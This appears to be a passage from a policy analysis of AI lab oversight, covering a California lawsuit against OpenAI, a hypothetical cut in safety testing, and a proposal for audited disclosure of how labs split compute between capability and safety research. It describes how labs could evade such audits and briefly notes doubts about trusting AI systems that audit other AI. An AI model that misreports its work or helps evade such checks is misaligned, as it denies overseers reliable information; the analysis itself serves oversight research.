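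The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, for every proven violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted one for each customer who had read a misleading safety claim, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices.

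The lawsuit could also produce evidence about how launches and safety work compete, because each side can demand the other's documents and courts can compel a company to hand over internal emails. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had pressed for faster model testing and that the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. A private class action over the break-in, under a California law against computer intrusion, could also produce such evidence.

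### A lab that cuts testing from four weeks to one

Suppose a lab plans four weeks of safety tests before a launch on 1 February 2027. Training finishes three weeks late but the lab keeps the launch date, so the testers get only one week. The lab has annual revenue of $20 billion, has signed the EU code and the White House accord, and sells its models in California and New York. In its system card, the lab reports the test results truthfully and describes the testing as "extensive". Its published framework doesn't include how long testing should take.

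| Rules | What they would reveal | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The time and resources the testers had, if the lab describes them fully | The AI Office | At release, or up to 15 business days later |
| SB 53, release report | Test results and the role of outside evaluators, but not the length of testing | Everyone | By release |
| SB 53, whistleblower rules | The cut itself, if a safety employee reports it as a danger | The attorney general | Whenever the employee comes forward |
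| RAISE Act | Much the same as California's release report | Everyone, with some filings to the state | Around release |
| White House accord | The cut, if the lab treats testing time as one of its controls | A committee of the lab's board | When the auditor reports |

In this version, the public never finds out, and customers who read the system card would have no reason to suspect a problem. The AI Office probably does find out, but only when the model is about to go on sale or is already on the market, which is too late to give the testers more time. It could question the lab and demand changes if it found that a week wasn't enough to assess the risks.

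If the lab's framework had promised four weeks of testing, the cut would violate SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and any tester on the lab's safety staff could report it to California's attorney general with legal protection. The lab might try to avoid this by rewriting the promise just before launch. It would have to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but by then the model might have been on sale for weeks.

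The lab could instead lie in its system card and say it had tested the final model for four weeks. That would be a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, at least for tests of dangers such as help with biological weapons. But if testers had spent the first three weeks on early checkpoints, the lab could argue that "four weeks of testing" was a reasonable description made in good faith, and it would have a fair chance of winning.

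The financial incentive to comply is weak even if the lab is sure to be caught. Three weeks of revenue is about $1.15 billion. If launching on time instead of three weeks late raises that revenue by 1 percent, the lab gains about $11.5 million, more than eleven times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. To make the cut unprofitable on these numbers, the state would have to prove at least 12 violations or win a larger remedy under another law. The EU's maximum fine of $600 million would outweigh the gain, but the Commission could impose a fine only if it showed that the lab had broken the AI Act.

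## A proposal for audited disclosure of compute use

No rule in the EU, California or New York requires labs to tell the public how they divide their compute. On 17 November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that labs publish the split, perhaps every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. Good auditing could probably confirm that a lab had deeply cut capability research. A small safety budget would be harder to confirm, because a modest error in labeling the compute could account for all of it.

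Dean and Larsen want the disclosures mainly to slow AI down. Once outsiders could trust the figures, labs would move compute from capability research to customers and safety research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They also aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan, which they published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. But readers who don't want a slowdown could still use the disclosures to find out whether launches take compute from safety work.

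### Recording every job

The lab starts by building a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry gives the type of chip, the chip-hours and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Who ran it | What else the lab records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, any jobs and AI agents it started, and the agent that started it |
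| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Using models inside the lab | An access key | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and which jobs it was watching |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many of the jobs. A coding session may use few chips but launch an experiment that uses thousands. An auditor could follow the links back from the experiment to find out what it was for.

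The records have one large gap because some customers have agreements under which the lab doesn't keep their conversations. For these customers, the database would show how much they used a model but not what they used it for.

Labs could build on existing practice. CSET notes that many large companies already track their compute use in detail, although there is no generally accepted standard for doing so. Records made while jobs run would be better evidence than the best-effort labels behind Anthropic's figure for one week in July.

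### Converting chips and choosing what to count

The lab next converts its chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. Dean and Larsen's sample database includes a training job that uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's newer GB200s. Epoch AI counts each GB200 as 2.53 H100s, so the job uses about 243,000 H100-hours.

Without this step, a lab could make its safety work look much bigger than it is. Amazon's Trainium2 chip is equivalent to about 0.66 of an H100. If a lab did all its safety research on Trainium2 chips and everything else on GB200s, safety research could account for 10 percent of the chip-hours but only 2.8 percent of the computing capacity.

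Epoch AI's ratios compare the chips' specified speeds, but their relative speeds may differ in real work. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to publish the ratios they use. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear rules for counting compute create loopholes, and propose seven principles for a standard. They are concerned with laws that apply above a certain cost or amount of compute, but unclear rules would also create loopholes in a published split of compute.

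The lab also needs a rule for whether to count compute that other companies use to run its models. According to Epoch AI, this made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total in 2025. If a lab used 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 10 percent for this purpose, leaving out the 10 percent would raise the reported research share to 71 percent without any change in what its chips were doing.

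### The example disclosure

AI and human reviewers then sort the jobs into categories, and the lab estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use. Dean and Larsen give an example result for a lab at full speed and another for a lab that has slowed down.

| Use | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
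| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count customer use that feeds into training towards the capability total, because the lab uses those conversations to build stronger models. The total therefore falls from 66 to 20 percent. If the lab had the equivalent of a million H100s, the slowdown would free 460,000 of them, and the number used for other research would grow from 40,000 to 110,000.

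Neither example shows what share of compute goes to safety research. "Other research" is research that does little to advance capability, which could include narrow product work as well as safety work. The 64 percent includes safety work that also makes models more capable. If that work took 8 of the 64 percentage points, the lab would be using up to 12 percent of its compute for safety research of some kind while publishing a figure of 4 percent.

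A series of these reports would still be very useful for studying launches. For example, they might show that in the two weeks after a launch, customer use rose from 19 to 25 percent of a lab's compute, while idle compute fell from 7 to 2 percent and other research fell from 4 to 3 percent. Outsiders could then see that the launch had used most of the idle compute and some of the compute for other research, while capability research had kept its share. The amount of compute for other research would have fallen along with its share, because even a lab whose total compute grows fourfold in a year adds only about 5 percent in two weeks.

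### Separating safety from capability research

The hardest step is deciding which research counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield wrote a definition for laws or voluntary promises that would limit such research. They wanted reasonable experts to agree on most cases, and they wanted limits on the research it covers to slow AI progress substantially, even if labs changed or reframed their projects to avoid the limits.

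A lab could meet all these aims by counting everything it does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves labs free to use the rest of their compute to make AI safer, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research fall outside the limit. Dean and Larsen take the same approach, counting any compute that improves capability, even if it also improves safety.

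Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer, because it is more likely to stay within the limits its developers set. But the training also makes the model better at almost any task, including AI research, so under this rule all of it counts as capability research.

Compute used to test whether a finished model would help someone make a biological weapon normally doesn't count toward the capability total, because testing doesn't change the model. But if the lab later trains a model on the test transcripts, the same work helps to build a stronger model. The lab may then have to relabel that compute and correct a report it has already published.

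Interpretability research is a borderline case for a different reason, because looking inside a model for signs of deception could also reveal how to design a better one. Westover and Sheffield wouldn't worry much about how to label a small interpretability project, since work that uses little compute barely changes the total. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but the disclosures would then reveal little about safety work that relies more on people than on chips.

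Over-counting capability research suits a policy meant to slow AI, but it is a poor way to measure safety work and could discourage some of it. Under a 15 percent cap, instruction training would compete with the lab's most ambitious capability experiments for the same limited compute. Casper and colleagues want accounting rules to avoid penalising responsible work to reduce risk, but this rule could penalise it.

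Labs could fix part of the problem by publishing a separate figure for work that improves both safety and capability. The work would still count towards the cap, but readers could see how much of it there was. If the definition proved too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for narrow safety or product work. That would make a limit easier to enforce, but it could also remove the line from which outsiders could learn the most about safety research.

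### How a report could mislead

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) explains that an auditor would have to check both whether the lab used the compute in its records as it claims and whether it used any compute that isn't in those records.

Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about compute held outside the company and capability research labelled as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, because staff may settle every doubtful case in the lab's favour if managers have to keep the capability figure low. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs explicitly deny both practices in each report, so that executives can't later say nobody asked.

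Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, picked at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If a tenth of the compute reported outside the capability category really went to capability research, there would be a 96 percent chance that the 30 included at least one mislabelled project. If only 2 percent was mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45 percent.

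These odds are only useful if the auditor recognises the mislabelled project. A lab could describe an experiment accurately and still leave out the part that made its models stronger, so the auditor would need to read the code and data for each project in the sample and talk to the people who ran it.

Dean and Larsen also want labs to face consequences for false reports. They suggest putting the disclosures first in the safety framework that California requires, and later in financial reports or under a dedicated law with serious penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures carefully if a mistake could get them into trouble. Executives could still lie, they accept, or staff could deceive their leaders. Only an audit at Brundage and colleagues' highest assurance level could rule out either.

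### What a 6 percent error would mean

Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a lab under a cap has a strong incentive to cheat. With additional auditing, they argue, it would be possible to limit the error to about 6 percent even then. (This has nothing to do with Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety.)

They summarise this claim without saying what the 6 percent is a share of. It is most likely a share of all the lab's compute, since the disclosure divides up that total. But it could also mean that 6 percent of the lab's real capability research is not counted, or that each published figure is accurate to within 6 percent of its own value. The table shows the worst case under each reading, using the slowed-down lab for capability research and the full-speed lab for other research.

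| The 6 percent is a share of | A reported 20% for capability could really be as much as | A reported 4% for other research could really be as little as |
|---|---|---|
| All the lab's compute | 26% | 0% |
| The lab's real capability compute | 21.3% | 0% |
| Each published figure | 21.2% | 3.8% |

The cut is deep however the error is interpreted. If the error is 6 points of all compute, the starting figure could have been 60 percent instead of 66, and the later figure could be 26 percent instead of 20. The lab would still have cut capability's share of its compute by more than half.

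On the first two readings, though, the auditor couldn't confirm that the lab did any other research. If the real capability total at full speed was 70.2 percent and 6 percent of it was left out of the count, the lab would report 66 percent. The missing 4.2 points would be more than enough to account for everything reported as other research. Even an increase from 4 to 11 percent could be doubtful, because with an error of 6 points, the earlier figure could be as high as 10 percent and the later one as low as 5.

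The same error would weaken a 15 percent cap, because a lab that used 21 percent for capability research could report 15. To be sure that a lab met the cap, a regulator would have to require a reported figure of 9 percent or less.

The random sample is a better check on the small category because all 30 projects come from it. If a thorough auditor found nothing wrong with any of them, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about a tenth of the category was mislabelled, and so that at least about 3.6 of the 4 points were genuine. Compute missing from the records would matter less here. If the lab had left out a tenth of its total, 4 percent of the recorded compute would be 3.6 percent of the true total.

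Outsiders who care about safety budgets should therefore ask for a thorough examination of the sampled projects, and for a sample of more than 30 if the lab can manage it. If the auditor checked 100 projects and found none mislabelled, the upper limit on the mislabelling rate would fall to about 3 percent. The sample would also need to separate safety from product work. Otherwise the auditor could confirm a figure of 4 percent for "other research" without knowing how much of it was for safety.

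### What cloud providers and chip makers could confirm

An auditor can't tell from a lab's own database whether the database is complete, but could compare it with billing records from cloud companies. These companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. If they billed a lab for 400 million chip-hours and its database covered only 350 million, the lab would have to explain the other 50 million.

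This check would be less independent at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which get most or all of their compute from their parent companies. An auditor who compared invoices would also miss compute rented from a supplier that nobody had mentioned.

Chip makers know how many chips they have sold, but they often sell to cloud companies rather than labs. Nvidia has told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed meaningfully to its revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is almost certainly OpenAI. Sales figures can put an upper limit on how much compute a lab could be hiding, but they can't show what the chips were used for.

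Outside estimates of a lab's total compute have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It relies on OpenAI's own power figures. A separate estimate from reported cloud spending is similar, at 1.64 million, but has an even wider range.

These estimates would be far too rough to verify a 6 percent error, but they could help expose a very large deception. A lab whose capability share was still 66 percent would have to leave more than half of its compute out of its records to report 20 percent by hiding chips alone. OpenAI could leave out about 28 percent and still be within Epoch AI's range. If it used all the hidden chips for capability research and reported 20 percent, the real share would be about 42 percent. That would seriously breach a cap but still be a substantial cut from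 66 percent.

Outsiders can learn much less about a job's purpose from hardware and cloud records. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference and that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. But safety and capability researchers both train and run models, so knowing whether a job was training or inference doesn't show which kind of research it served. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or soon, which is right only if "allocation" means broad categories of use.

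A simpler policy would fit this evidence better. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested enforcing a temporary pause by requiring labs to use all their compute for inference. Cloud providers could help check compliance without deciding whether a project counted as safety work.

New tools might eventually let auditors check how a lab uses compute without trusting the lab's records. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes tools for proving that chips are running only inference, or that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo is developing such tools, so it has an interest in their success. If the tools worked, an auditor could approve the code for a safety experiment and then confirm that the lab had run it.

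David (in Somerville) (2026), who warns that he isn't an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that these tools weren't ready to deploy at the start of December 2026. The tools also wouldn't find a data centre that the auditor didn't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for checking compute, treats that problem as important but out of scope.

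Much of this research is about treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), for instance, examines how states could check whether others are keeping an agreement. Auditing a willing lab should be easier, because the lab can give the auditor its invoices, open its data centres and let staff answer questions.

### The costs in effort and secrecy

Reading the records would be a big job even with AI. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the evidence (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). If each two-week audit cost as much, a year of audits would cost $10.4 million, or about 0.02 percent of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

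Cost is therefore a minor problem for a leading lab. Reliability is a bigger one, because METR wasn't sure it could trust what its AI reported about the other AI. An auditor who used AI to label jobs would have the same doubt and need people to recheck a random sample of the labels.

Technical proof could take much more compute than reading logs. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* presents a tool that lets an auditor verify a job without seeing the underlying data. Its developer says verification takes 10 percent as much compute as the job itself. Verifying every job would take 10 percent of the lab's compute, more than twice the 4 percent that goes to other research in the full-speed example. Verifying only that other research would take 0.4 percent.

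Labs would probably object most strongly to the loss of secrecy. Rivals could infer from a sudden rise in capability research that a large training run had started, and the chip-conversion ratios could reveal which chips a lab relied on. A lab could publish each report a few months late to protect its plans, but the public would then learn of a cut in safety work only after the launch that caused it.

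The auditor would need to see much more than the public would, including code and datasets that a competitor would pay a great deal for. Labs may hesitate most over the compute split, the one check that Anthropic reportedly dropped from METR's assessment.

If only one lab published how it splits its compute, it would give its rivals information and get none back. If a law made every leading lab publish on the same day and in the same form, none of them would have that reason to refuse.
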